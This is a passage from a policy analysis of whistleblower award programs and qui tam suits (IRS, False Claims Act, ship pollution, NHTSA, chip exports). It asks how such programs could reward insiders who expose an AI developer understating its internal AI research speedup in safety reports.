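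Secrecy can also weaken employee protection. The 2019 law forbids retaliation against tax whistleblowers, and the Labor Department enforces that ban. But the Whistleblower Office has asked Congress to state clearly that it may give the Labor Department confidential tax information in retaliation cases. Until Congress does, the IRS may be unable to help the Labor Department protect whistleblowers.

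### What an AI award could copy or avoid

The mandatory award is the strongest part of the IRS design. A researcher with $5 million at stake can't rely on an agency's promise that it *may* pay her. A minimum share also stops officials from deciding, once they have the money, that her help was worth very little. The IRS paid larger percentages for mandatory awards in fiscal 2024, which fits this reasoning but doesn't prove it, because those cases were also much bigger.

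A minimum share doesn't help a whistleblower whose case is too small to qualify. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single false report wouldn't meet the IRS's $2 million threshold. An AI award that copied the threshold without raising the penalties would pay only when a developer had committed several violations.

Court review makes the right to payment more credible, but it is currently limited. The Tax Court reviews awards for abuse of discretion, according to Bill Sponsor's bill summary, *IRS Whistleblower Program Improvement Act*. This roughly means that it checks whether the IRS acted unreasonably instead of deciding for itself what the award should be. The court also relies mainly on the record the IRS compiled. Law360's *Tax Court Won't Add Docs In Whistleblower Award Row* reports that in August 2026 the court refused to let a man add documents to that record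 because he hadn't shown they were necessary. If the IRS never opened a case, an appeal can't create an award because there is no money to share.

The proposed Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act would strengthen court review of awards, protect them from the automatic budget cuts and improve whistleblowers' privacy, according to Fox Rothschild's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act Title VII Whistleblowers* (2026). A separate House bill, *H.R. 7959 AINS* (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026), would have the Tax Court consider each award afresh, using the IRS record and any new or previously unavailable evidence.

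The Senate passed the broader act without objection on September 30 (Erb, 2026, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*). On November 10, business groups were still urging the House to pass it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act*). The bill will expire if the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends.

The Senate bill also has a section on interest for whistleblower awards. Interest would help a lot if it ran from the day the taxpayer paid, but much less if it began only after the refund deadline, because the IRS already pays mandatory awards in an average of 48 days once it has met every legal requirement.

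Waiting for final collection protects the government but makes the award worth much less to the whistleblower. Suppose the government discounts future payments at 3 percent a year and the whistleblower at 7 percent. A 30 percent award paid in ten years costs the government as much as a 22 percent award today, but the whistleblower values it like a 15 percent award today. Both would be better off with an immediate 20 percent award, if the government could be sure of keeping the money it had collected.

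That condition should be easier to meet for a false AI report than for unpaid tax, because a fine has no tax refund deadline. A developer could still appeal the fine for years, though. An AI agency could also pay part of the award before final collection, such as after confirming that the report was false.

An AI agency would also need to investigate much faster than the IRS. Tax that a company owed in 2016 is still worth collecting in 2026, with interest. But if a developer's research is moving nearly twice as fast as the developer told the government, officials need to know within months, while they can still prepare for the systems the developer is about to build.

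## How qui tam suits work and when a false AI report is a false claim

The SEC and the IRS decide which tips to pursue. The False Claims Act gives an insider more control, because she can sue in the government's name and can usually continue the case if the Justice Department declines to take it over. But the Act protects federal money, and a developer that understates its acceleration in a safety report isn't normally asking the government for money or avoiding a debt to it. An insider will therefore rarely have a case unless the developer also sells AI to the government.

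### One suit, from complaint to payment

The nurse from the earlier example, whose hospital bills Medicare for operations nobody performed, starts by filing a complaint under seal, so the public can't read it and the hospital doesn't receive a copy. The government does get a copy, and has at least 60 days to investigate before deciding whether to take over the case. Judges can extend that period for good cause, and some investigations last for years.

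If the Justice Department intervenes, its lawyers run the case and the nurse plays a secondary role. If it declines, she can go ahead with her own lawyers. She then does more of the work at greater risk, so the Act gives her a larger share of any recovery.

| | Government intervenes | Government declines |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the case | Justice Department | Relator and her lawyers |
| Relator's share | 15–25% | 25–30% |
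| Her share of $6 million | $900,000 to $1.5 million | $1.5 million to $1.8 million |

A defendant found liable pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The U.S. Code (2020) sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled both figures. If the hospital collected $2 million for the imaginary operations, tripling that amount gives the $6 million in the table. If it sent 200 false bills, the penalties would add more than $2 million.

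The Act also gives relators a reason to file quickly. *Qui Tam*, an overview from the Congressional Research Service, describes a first-to-file rule that bars copycat suits. An insider at Larkfield who waited could therefore lose the whole claim to a colleague who filed first. A second rule bars suits based on allegations that are already public, unless the relator is an original source of the information.

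According to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §3730*, a relator who suffers retaliation has three years to sue for her job back, double back pay with interest, and her legal costs. These remedies cover contractors and agents as well as employees, including people whom SB 53 leaves out. But they protect efforts to stop false claims, not every complaint about misconduct.

A relator also gives up some secrecy. Unlike an anonymous SEC tipster, she is a party to a lawsuit, and the court normally unseals her complaint once the government has decided whether to join the case.

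### Going ahead without the government

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record was 980, set a year earlier.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All False Claims Act settlements and judgments | Over $6.8 billion |
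| From qui tam suits | $5.34 billion |
| From qui tam suits the government declined | $2.29 billion |
| Awarded to relators | About $330 million |

The declined cases accounted for 43 percent of the qui tam total, but most of that money may never be paid, so the figure may overstate how well relators do alone. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* points out that a $1.6 billion judgment against the drugmaker Janssen and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits, are on appeal. Without them, the declined cases produced about $400 million.

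The appeals also help explain why relators received only about 6 percent of the qui tam total, when the Act normally gives them at least 15 percent. Their awards fell 31 percent from the year before, according to Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025*. Even so, the $330 million they received is more than the SEC's awards that year and the IRS's payments the year before combined.

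These totals are a poor guide to a typical case. The law firm Covington calculates that six cases accounted for nearly 60 percent of all recoveries. Health care accounted for most of the money, but nearly two-thirds of the new suits concerned neither health care nor defense. TAF Coalition reports that the Justice Department appears to attribute the growth in suits to "data miners" who use AI to search public records for fraud. That method wouldn't work on Larkfield, because the 2.5 figure exists only in internal records.

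The government can still end a suit it has declined to join, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky* in 2023. On November 13, 2026, a federal appeals court applied that rule to a suit by Brook Jackson, who had helped run test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Jackson worked for a contractor, Ventavia, for about two weeks in 2020. She raised concerns with her supervisors and then with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the same day she went to the FDA, saying she wasn't a "good fit".

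Jackson sued in January 2021. She later alleged that false trial data had led the FDA to authorize the vaccine, and that the government had then bought doses because of the authorization. The Justice Department first declined to take part in the case, but later intervened and asked the judge to dismiss it. It argued that her claims had no merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that disputes over documents would burden several agencies. The judge agreed, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026). The court also upheld the dismissal of Jackson's retaliation claim under the Act, which the trial judge had rejected because she hadn't adequately alleged protected activity or shown that Ventavia knew of any.

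An insider at an AI developer could face both problems. If the Defense Department relied on Larkfield's models, it might ask the Justice Department to stop a suit that threatened the supply. The Act might not protect a researcher who told her manager that the reported speedup was wrong but didn't mention federal money.

The relator still has an advantage over a tipster. An agency can simply ignore a tip, but to end a qui tam suit the government has to file a motion and give the relator a chance to be heard. When the government first declined Jackson's case, the court made her complaint public by unsealing it. If the same happened in a suit against Larkfield, the public would learn of the alleged gap between 1.3 and 2.5 even if the relator recovered no money. Larkfield's rivals would learn of it too, even if the allegation was wrong.

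### Why a false filing usually isn't a false claim

The hospital breaks the Act by asking for money it hasn't earned. A company can also break it with a *reverse false claim*, which means hiding a debt to the government or making a false statement to avoid paying it.

Larkfield's safety report doesn't ask for payment, so an insider would have to argue that it conceals a debt. If Congress had passed a law that required honest reports and carried a fine, she might say that Larkfield broke the law and is hiding the facts that would lead the government to collect the fine. Federal appeals courts have rejected this reasoning in cases about dangerous chemicals.

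#### The unpaid fine

Jeffrey Simoneaux, an employee of the chemical company DuPont, alleged that it had leaked sulfur dioxide and sulfur trioxide without notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Toxic Substances Control Act requires manufacturers to tell the EPA about substantial risks to health or the environment, and the EPA could fine a violator up to $37,500 per violation per day. Simoneaux argued that DuPont already owed this money, although the EPA had neither fined the company nor started proceedings to do so.

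The dispute was about the word "obligation", which the False Claims Act defines as "an established duty, whether or not fixed". Simoneaux thought "whether or not fixed" covered a fine that nobody had imposed yet. In *United States ex rel. Simoneaux v. E.I. duPont de Nemours & Company* (Smith, 2016), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi disagreed. It held that the amount of a debt can be uncertain, but the duty to pay has to exist already. Since the EPA could decide to impose no fine, DuPont didn't yet owe anything.

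The federal government supported DuPont, arguing that a law backed by a possible fine "creates an obligation to obey the law, not an obligation to pay money". The history of the definition also supported this reading. When Congress rewrote the Act in 2009, an early draft covered "contingent" duties, but the Senate voted 94 to 1 to replace that wording.

Smith also worried about the consequences of Simoneaux's theory. A federal regulation forbids roller-skating at the National Institutes of Health. If every possible fine were a debt, anyone who saw a skater there could sue for three times the fine, plus a False Claims Act penalty of at least $5,000.

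#### Information as property

In *Kasowitz v. BASF*, a law firm acted as the relator. It accused BASF, Covestro, Dow and Huntsman of failing to tell the EPA about the health risks of isocyanates, which are used to make polyurethane foam. The firm repeated the argument about unpaid fines and also argued that the risk information was itself property that the companies had kept from the government.

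The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected both arguments in July 2019. According to Midpage's *United States ex rel. Kasowitz*, the court held that the EPA had a regulatory interest in learning about the risks but didn't own the information. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a pro-business group, notes that the firm had sought billions of dollars. The government again sided with the companies.

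Larkfield's speedup study resembles the unreported chemical research because a regulator might badly need it but doesn't own it. The FRONTIER Act's fines would fail for the same reason as the EPA's. Under these rulings, Larkfield wouldn't owe the $90 million penalty from the earlier example until the government imposed it.

By then a relator would probably be too late, because the Act bars private suits over matters that are already the subject of a government case for money. She can't sue before the government seeks the fine either, because Larkfield doesn't owe anything yet. She could have a new case if Larkfield then lied to avoid paying the fine.

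#### Duties that arise automatically

Smith contrasted fines with customs duties. If an importer fails to mark goods properly, federal law can impose a duty of 10 percent of the goods' value. The law itself creates that debt, even if officials discover it only later, so hiding the missing marks can be a reverse false claim.

The same could be true of an AI fee. Suppose Congress charged developers $5 million a year if AI less than doubled the pace of their research and $30 million otherwise. By reporting that AI multiplied its pace by 1.3 instead of 2.5, Larkfield would avoid $25 million a year. A relator could then seek three times that, $75 million, for each year, plus penalties. No such fee exists, and creating one would give developers a new reason to understate their acceleration.

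### A false score that did lead to payment

A false report is more likely to fall under the Act if a developer makes it under a government contract. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million over false claims about its cybersecurity. Its contracts with the Army and the Air Force required it to protect sensitive data according to a federal standard. It also had to score its own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110.

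MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the true score was −142. The company left the score of 104 in the Defense Department's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It admitted these facts in the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

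Foley (2025) identifies the relator as Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, who filed suit in January 2023. On March 17, 2025, the government told the court it would intervene to settle the case, according to Berich's lawyers at the Whistleblower Law Collaborative. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement.

The false score mattered because MORSECORP was billing the Army. *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's pay depended partly on meeting the security rules. When it billed the Army knowing that it hadn't met them, it made a false claim for payment. If it had sent the same score to an agency that paid it nothing, Berich would have had roughly the same problem as Simoneaux.

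The MORSECORP case looks a lot like Larkfield's. Both companies assessed themselves, a second assessment gave a very different number, and few people could compare the two. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment came out lower. But MORSECORP's contracts required a score and the government had fixed the scoring method in advance, whereas Larkfield could still argue about what 1.3 meant.

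Berich waited 26 months for the government to intervene, but MORSECORP corrected its score within five months of his complaint. That is encouraging for anyone who cares more about the report than the money. His award of $851,000 was modest, though. Even if an AI researcher were certain to get that much, it would cover less than a third of her $3 million expected loss in the earlier model.

### When an AI contract could supply the claim

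The federal government is already a large customer of AI developers. In 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, to use their AI on classified networks.

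Suppose the Defense Department pays Larkfield $40 million a year for its models. Every invoice under such a contract is a claim for federal money. Connecting the invoice to an understatement in the developer's reports is harder.

| What the contract requires | What Larkfield does | Strength of a suit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model, with nothing about research | Reports 1.3 to California only | Very weak |
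| Compliance with all applicable laws | Reports 1.3 to California only | Weak, unless the department treats such violations as serious |
| An acceleration figure, with no definition | Reports 1.3 on an unstated baseline | Depends on what managers believed |
| A figure under a fixed definition, as a condition of payment | Reports 1.3 when its own result is 2.5 | Strong, if the figure matters to the department |

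The Defense Department might have a practical reason to want the figure. If AI agents do most of Larkfield's research, people have probably checked less of the code and training behind the model. A military buyer could respond by testing the model longer for hidden flaws or sabotage. Understating the figure would then affect how the department handled the model, and perhaps whether it paid for it.

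#### Would the figure have changed the payment?

Under the Act, a false statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" a payment or is capable of influencing one. In 2016, the Supreme Court explained how to apply this test in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*. A teenage girl in Massachusetts had died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that several of the people who treated her were unqualified or unsupervised, and they sued because the clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

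The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out. The clinic had billed for specific kinds of therapy under codes that implied its staff were properly qualified. It could be liable if the omitted facts made that description misleading and mattered to payment. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide.

*Escobar* also made materiality hard to prove. Labeling a rule a condition of payment in the contract helps but doesn't settle the question, and it isn't enough that the government *could* have refused to pay. Courts look at what officials actually do, so a violation is probably material if officials regularly refuse to pay over it, and probably not if they know about it and keep paying.

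This test is hard to meet in a suit about acceleration, because there is no record of a federal buyer refusing to pay a developer over a speedup figure. The department might also know roughly what the true figure was, since its staff can read METR's estimate for Anthropic and a developer might brief officials privately. If a department official had seen the 2.5 study and approved the next invoice anyway, Larkfield would have a strong defense. A relator would want an email in which an official said that a speedup above 2 would trigger extra testing or a pause.

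#### Did Larkfield know?

The relator must also show that Larkfield knew its statement was false. PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §3729* summarizes the standard as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. An executive who suspected that the study would contradict the report, and told its authors not to send him the result, could meet this standard without seeing the number 2.5.

In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court considered pharmacies that offered customers low discount prices but reported higher ones to government health programs as their "usual and customary" prices. The companies argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Court unanimously held that the test was what the companies themselves believed, so a company that thought its claim was false can't defend itself with a plausible reading it found later.

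The ruling would help an insider who had evidence that Larkfield chose its definition to get a low result. Even if Larkfield's lawyers showed that a reasonable company could measure acceleration against last year, that wouldn't be a defense if the messages showed that managers thought the contract called for a comparison with no AI. Managers who sincerely rejected the study would have a good defense, as they would in an SEC case.

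#### What would the government have lost?

The size of triple damages depends heavily on how a court measures the loss. If the court decided that the Defense Department would never have bought the model, it might treat the whole $40 million as lost and award $120 million. Larkfield would reply that the model worked and the department used it every day. If the only proven harm was $1 million of testing that the department should have done earlier, triple damages would be $3 million. Penalties on twelve monthly invoices would add well under $1 million.

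The difference can decide whether money alone justifies an insider's reporting. If the government intervenes, she gets 20 percent, and the other values in the earlier model are unchanged, she needs a sanction of about $214 million. Because the Act triples the government's loss, a loss of about $71 million is enough. A fully tainted $200 million contract would easily exceed that, with a possible sanction of $600 million and an expected award of $8.4 million. In the $3 million case, her expected award would be $42,000.

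#### The Senate's contractor bill

Congress could make the link between reports and payments much clearer. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions.

As Vincent describes the bill, these contractors would have to report on their security practices, on who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and on "unprompted autonomous actions" and other worrying behavior by their AI. They would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and serious model problems within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. PolicyRisk's *S. 4656* describes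 an earlier Gillibrand bill, from June, with similar deadlines for incident reports.

The certification would be the most useful part for a relator because she could compare a signed statement with internal records for the same 90 days, as Berich could compare the 104 with the −142. But internal AI acceleration isn't among the subjects that Vincent lists, and a certification wouldn't automatically make every error material to payment. The Defense Department could fix both problems in its detailed regulations by asking for the acceleration figure and saying when it would withhold payment. If the bill's focus on insider threats led developers to restrict access to research records, though, fewer employees could spot a false report.

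### State laws can reach further

Many states have their own false claims laws, which can cover more than the federal Act. The federal Act excludes claims and statements made under the federal tax code (text at OpenJurist). But New York has allowed qui tam suits over state taxes since 2010, if the taxpayer has at least $1 million in annual income or sales and the state has lost more than $350,000.

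In 2018 the phone company Sprint agreed to pay $330 million to settle a New York suit over sales tax it hadn't collected on wireless plans, and the relator received more than $60 million. If Larkfield had used false job descriptions to cut its New York taxes, the accountant from the earlier IRS example could sue under state law instead of only sending in a tip and waiting.

New York's law still wouldn't cover a false safety report that cost the state no money. An insider who argued that Larkfield owed an unpaid fine under the RAISE Act would probably face the same objection that Simoneaux did. But the tax rule shows that legislators can extend qui tam suits to subjects the federal Act leaves out.

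California already lets private people enforce some regulatory fines, as well as sue over money that companies owe the state. Under its Private Attorneys General Act, employees can sue for civil penalties over labor violations when the state doesn't bring a case. The state keeps most of the penalty and the affected workers share the rest. The act doesn't apply to SB 53, whose penalties only the state attorney general can seek.

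### Whether qui tam suits are constitutional

Any AI law built on qui tam suits would also face a dispute over whether Congress can let private people sue for the government. In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida became the first to hold that the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed that decision on September 1, 2026.

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, accusing them of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to intervene, and the parties fought over the case for several years. In 2024 the companies attacked the Act itself, using three parts of Article II of the Constitution:

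- The Appointments Clause says how the government must appoint its officers. The companies argued that a relator acts as an officer without an appointment.
- The Take Care Clause requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. They argued that the president has too little control over relators.
- The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president. They argued that suing for the United States is part of that power.

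The trial judge accepted the first argument and didn't rule on the others. The appeals court's opinion, reproduced in full in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), explains why the judge was wrong. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must hold a "continuing" position and exercise significant authority. A relator's position isn't continuing, because it lasts for one case, she gets at most a single payment if she wins, and nobody can replace her if she gives up.

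The court compared relators to a surgeon whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that the surgeon wasn't an officer. The companies instead compared relators to an independent counsel, a temporary prosecutor whom the Supreme Court did treat as an officer in 1988. But when an independent counsel resigned, a successor could take over the investigation. If a relator dies, her estate can continue her claim, but no new relator takes her place.

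Because a relator doesn't hold a continuing position, the court didn't have to decide whether she exercises significant authority. It sent the Take Care and Vesting arguments back to the trial judge. Cleary Gottlieb, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), sees some hope for the companies on those arguments, because the judge had already said that relators exercise "core executive power". Siler and Porter (2026) point out in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions in Zafirov Case* that the companies may also ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

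Two other appeals raise the same questions, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Janssen is challenging the $1.6 billion judgment in the declined case described above. The appeals court in Philadelphia heard the appeal in March 2026 and then sent it to mediation, so the court may never rule. In *Taylor*, a Texas medical practice that lost a jury trial over Medicare billing has appealed to the court that decided *Simoneaux*. That court upheld qui tam suits in 2001, but two of its judges expressed doubts in 2025. The Justice Department has joined *Taylor* and *Zafirov* to defend the Act.

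The Supreme Court could settle whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional, but it hasn't been eager to. Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett said in 2023 that the constitutional objections deserved consideration, and Thomas and Kavanaugh repeated the point in 2025. But in May 2026 the Court declined to hear *Streck v. Eli Lilly*, a case in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sought to have the provisions struck down (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co.*). Every federal appeals court that has decided the question has upheld the provisions.

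State qui tam laws could face separate challenges. Two justices of the Texas Supreme Court have suggested testing whether their state's qui tam law complies with the Texas constitution, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Considers Constitutionality of the False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions* (2025).

A Supreme Court ruling against relators would hurt insiders most in the cases the government declines. The SEC and IRS programs wouldn't face the same objection, because government lawyers bring those cases and the whistleblower only supplies information. Congress could pay for tips about false AI reports in the same way, but insiders would then depend on an agency's willingness to act.

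## Rewards for exposing false technical records in shipping, car safety and chip exports

A qui tam suit requires a government loss or an unpaid debt, and a false safety report usually causes neither. In some fields, Congress has avoided this problem by giving whistleblowers a share of the fine. Two of these programs, for ship pollution and car safety, have paid engineers whose employers hid technical facts from regulators. The Senate has passed a bill to create a third, for illegal exports of AI chips.

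In all three fields, companies keep their own records, and often only insiders can tell that a record is false. The same is true of AI developers' records of how much AI speeds up their own research. Officials can inspect a pipe, an engine or a crate of chips, but it's much less clear what they could inspect at a developer that understates its research speed.

### The pipe on the Caribbean Princess

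Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room. International rules generally let a crew pump it overboard only after cleaning it to no more than 15 parts of oil per million. The crew must note each discharge in an oil record book, which inspectors can read in port. At sea, usually nobody else sees what the engineers do, so they can dump dirty water and write down a clean discharge or nothing.

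The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships applies these rules in the United States. Prosecutors can charge a shipping company if its ship arrives in a U.S. port with a false record book, even when the crew dumped the oil far from American waters. If the company is convicted, the court can give up to half of the fine under the Act to the people whose information led to the conviction.

In August 2013, Christopher Keays, a newly hired Scottish engineer on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess, learned that colleagues had used a "magic pipe" to bypass the cleaning equipment off the coast of England. He photographed the pipe, according to the law firm Wisner Baum. The ship had discharged about 4,227 gallons of oily waste. Courthouse News reports that the engineers ran clean seawater through the monitoring equipment at the same time, which created a false digital record of a legal discharge.

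Keays went to the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which passed his evidence to the U.S. Coast Guard. Inspectors examined the ship in England and again when it reached New York on September 14. Some crew members lied to them both times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Without the photographs, the inspectors might have had only a new employee's word against that of his colleagues.

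Princess Cruise Lines agreed in December 2016 to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million. gCaptain's *Carnival's Princess Cruises to Pay Record $40 Million Over Illegal Dumping* (2016) calls this the largest criminal penalty ever for deliberate pollution from a ship. A federal judge in Miami imposed the sentence in 2017 and awarded Keays $1 million, less than four years after the discharge.

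That award was the maximum, half of the fine under the pollution act, but it was only 2.5 percent of the $40 million Princess paid. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *One Million Dollars Issued to a Whistleblower for Reporting Ocean Pollution Violations* explains that only $2 million of the total was a fine under the act. The rest was $27 million for conspiracy, $1 million for obstruction and $10 million for community service projects, and Keays had no claim to any of it. An AI award tied only to the fine for a false report could be similarly small if prosecutors won most of the money on other charges.

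A million dollars is probably many years' pay for a junior ship's engineer. The median Anthropic engineer earns it in less than two.

The case also put Princess on probation, and Whistleblower Network News reports that the company later paid another $20 million for violating the terms of that probation.

### Hyundai's engines

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. Carmakers must promptly report safety defects to the agency and recall the affected cars, but they learn about most defects before the agency does, from their own tests and repair records.

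In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer from South Korea, flew to Washington with an internal report by Hyundai's quality control team. Posky (2021) writes in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million* that Kim told NHTSA the company wasn't doing enough about an engine defect that made crashes more likely. Kim's lawyers say Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding a design flaw that caused engines to seize and catch fire.

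NHTSA found that the two companies recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and gave it inaccurate information about the defects, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021). In November 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of $210 million, of which $81 million went to the government. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim $24.3 million, which was 30 percent of the $81 million and the largest share the law allowed. Thirty percent of the full $210 million would have been $63 million.

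This case resembles Larkfield's more than the bypass pipe case does, because NHTSA had to consider what the companies knew as well as what was wrong with the engines. Engineers can honestly disagree about whether a handful of failures amounts to a safety defect, just as Larkfield's managers might honestly reject the 2.5 study. An internal report can show that a company's own experts had identified the problem before the company told the regulator.

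But a dispute about an engine gets easier to settle over time, because if the defect is real, more engines fail and investigators can take them apart. A dispute about how much AI sped up Larkfield's research may never be settled that way, because nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI. Larkfield's later models would give some indication of its pace, but they also depend on computing power and good ideas.

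Kim waited about five years for the award, the same delay as in the earlier model of an insider's choice. With the model's other values, the award from an $81 million sanction would be worth about $1.7 million in expectation to an AI researcher, less than her expected loss of $3 million. If strong documents raised her chance of success from one in ten to one in five, the award would be worth $3.4 million and she would speak up for the money alone.

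Kim also acted before NHTSA had written any rules for the program. Congress created it in 2015 and let the agency pay awards immediately, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). NHTSA started writing the rules in April 2023 and finished in December 2024. They allow awards of 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects when original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. An AI award program could also start before its detailed rules were ready, but a cautious insider might not risk her career on a program that had never paid anyone.

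### Smuggled AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around this by sending chips through other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules with few staff. In June 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025).

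Grunewald argues that awards would help BIS because employees of exporters, server makers, resellers and data centers are well placed to notice violations. An employee could bring invoices, serial numbers and photographs of servers being repacked. Her messages might be even more useful, because they could show that the company knew about a violation. BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil fines without evidence of that knowledge, and the chips alone can't prove it.

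Outsiders can sometimes detect a violation by examining the hardware. The research firm TechInsights found that a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation to the U.S. government, but millions of chips had already reached China. Grunewald estimates that an insider who reported the violation when TSMC had made half of those chips could have received more than $150 million. Paying insiders can be worthwhile even when outsiders can find physical evidence, because insiders can report a violation sooner.

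#### What the bill would pay for

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so an illegal $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. In the earlier model, a $60 million award has an expected value of $4.2 million, more than an AI researcher's expected loss. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, however much the developer gains by lying.

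The bill also sets deadlines that would help with the long waits and silence of the IRS program:

- The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it was.
- It would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, though it could leave out sensitive details.
- It would have to launch the program within 120 days of the bill becoming law.

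Foreign citizens could claim awards, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad. People could report anonymously but might have to identify themselves to be paid. Compliance and audit staff would usually have to wait 120 days after telling the company, as they do under the SEC's rules. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for her job back and double back pay.

The bill does not guarantee whistleblowers an award. It says the department "may pay" one, so the 10 percent minimum applies only if officials decide to pay. Awards also come only from fines. If the government seized a shipment of smuggled chips but never collected a fine, the person who reported it would apparently get nothing.

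#### Where the money would come from

Fines from whistleblower cases would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for awards and for staff to review tips. At the end of the year, any money left and not set aside for outstanding awards would go to the Treasury.

Such a fund would need money from fines to attract whistleblowers, but Grunewald argues that it could start without waiting for their tips, because BIS already collects fines every year. The median since 1996 is about $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation. But under the text the Senate passed, only fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower would enter the fund. BIS would have to pay the start-up costs from its existing budget, which was $191 million when Grunewald wrote.

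Collecting the fines could be harder still. Small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia may have no assets in the United States, and some couldn't pay a fine that matched the value of the shipment, so an insider with perfect proof could receive nothing. An AI award would be easier to run in this respect, because the largest American developers have plenty of money and can't easily disappear.

Whistleblowers would also depend on the government finishing its cases. Commerce Department investigators began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, in 2024. The case later moved to the Justice Department, and no charges were public by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Such a transfer could complicate funding under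 the bill, since the fund appears to receive only fines from actions the Commerce Department brings itself.

#### Where the bill stands

Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously on May 20, 2026. A House committee had approved its own version a month earlier, but Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* showed no vote by the full House as of June.

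*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip export bills to the annual defense bill. The whistleblower bill is not among them and will expire with this Congress unless it passes first.

One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Officials could then discover some smuggling without an informant, but no device can measure how much AI speeds up a company's research.

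### How an official could check the tip

| Field | Record the company keeps | Proof an insider could bring | What officials could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Oil record book, monitor readings | Photographs of a bypass pipe | Pipes, tanks and pumps |
| Cars | Defect reports to NHTSA | Internal quality report | Failed engines, repair records |
| Chips | Export documents naming the buyer | Invoices, serial numbers, messages | Chips and the places they should be |
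| Internal AI acceleration | Summary of internal-use risk | Speedup study, drafts, board papers | Code, AI agents' logs, model test scores |

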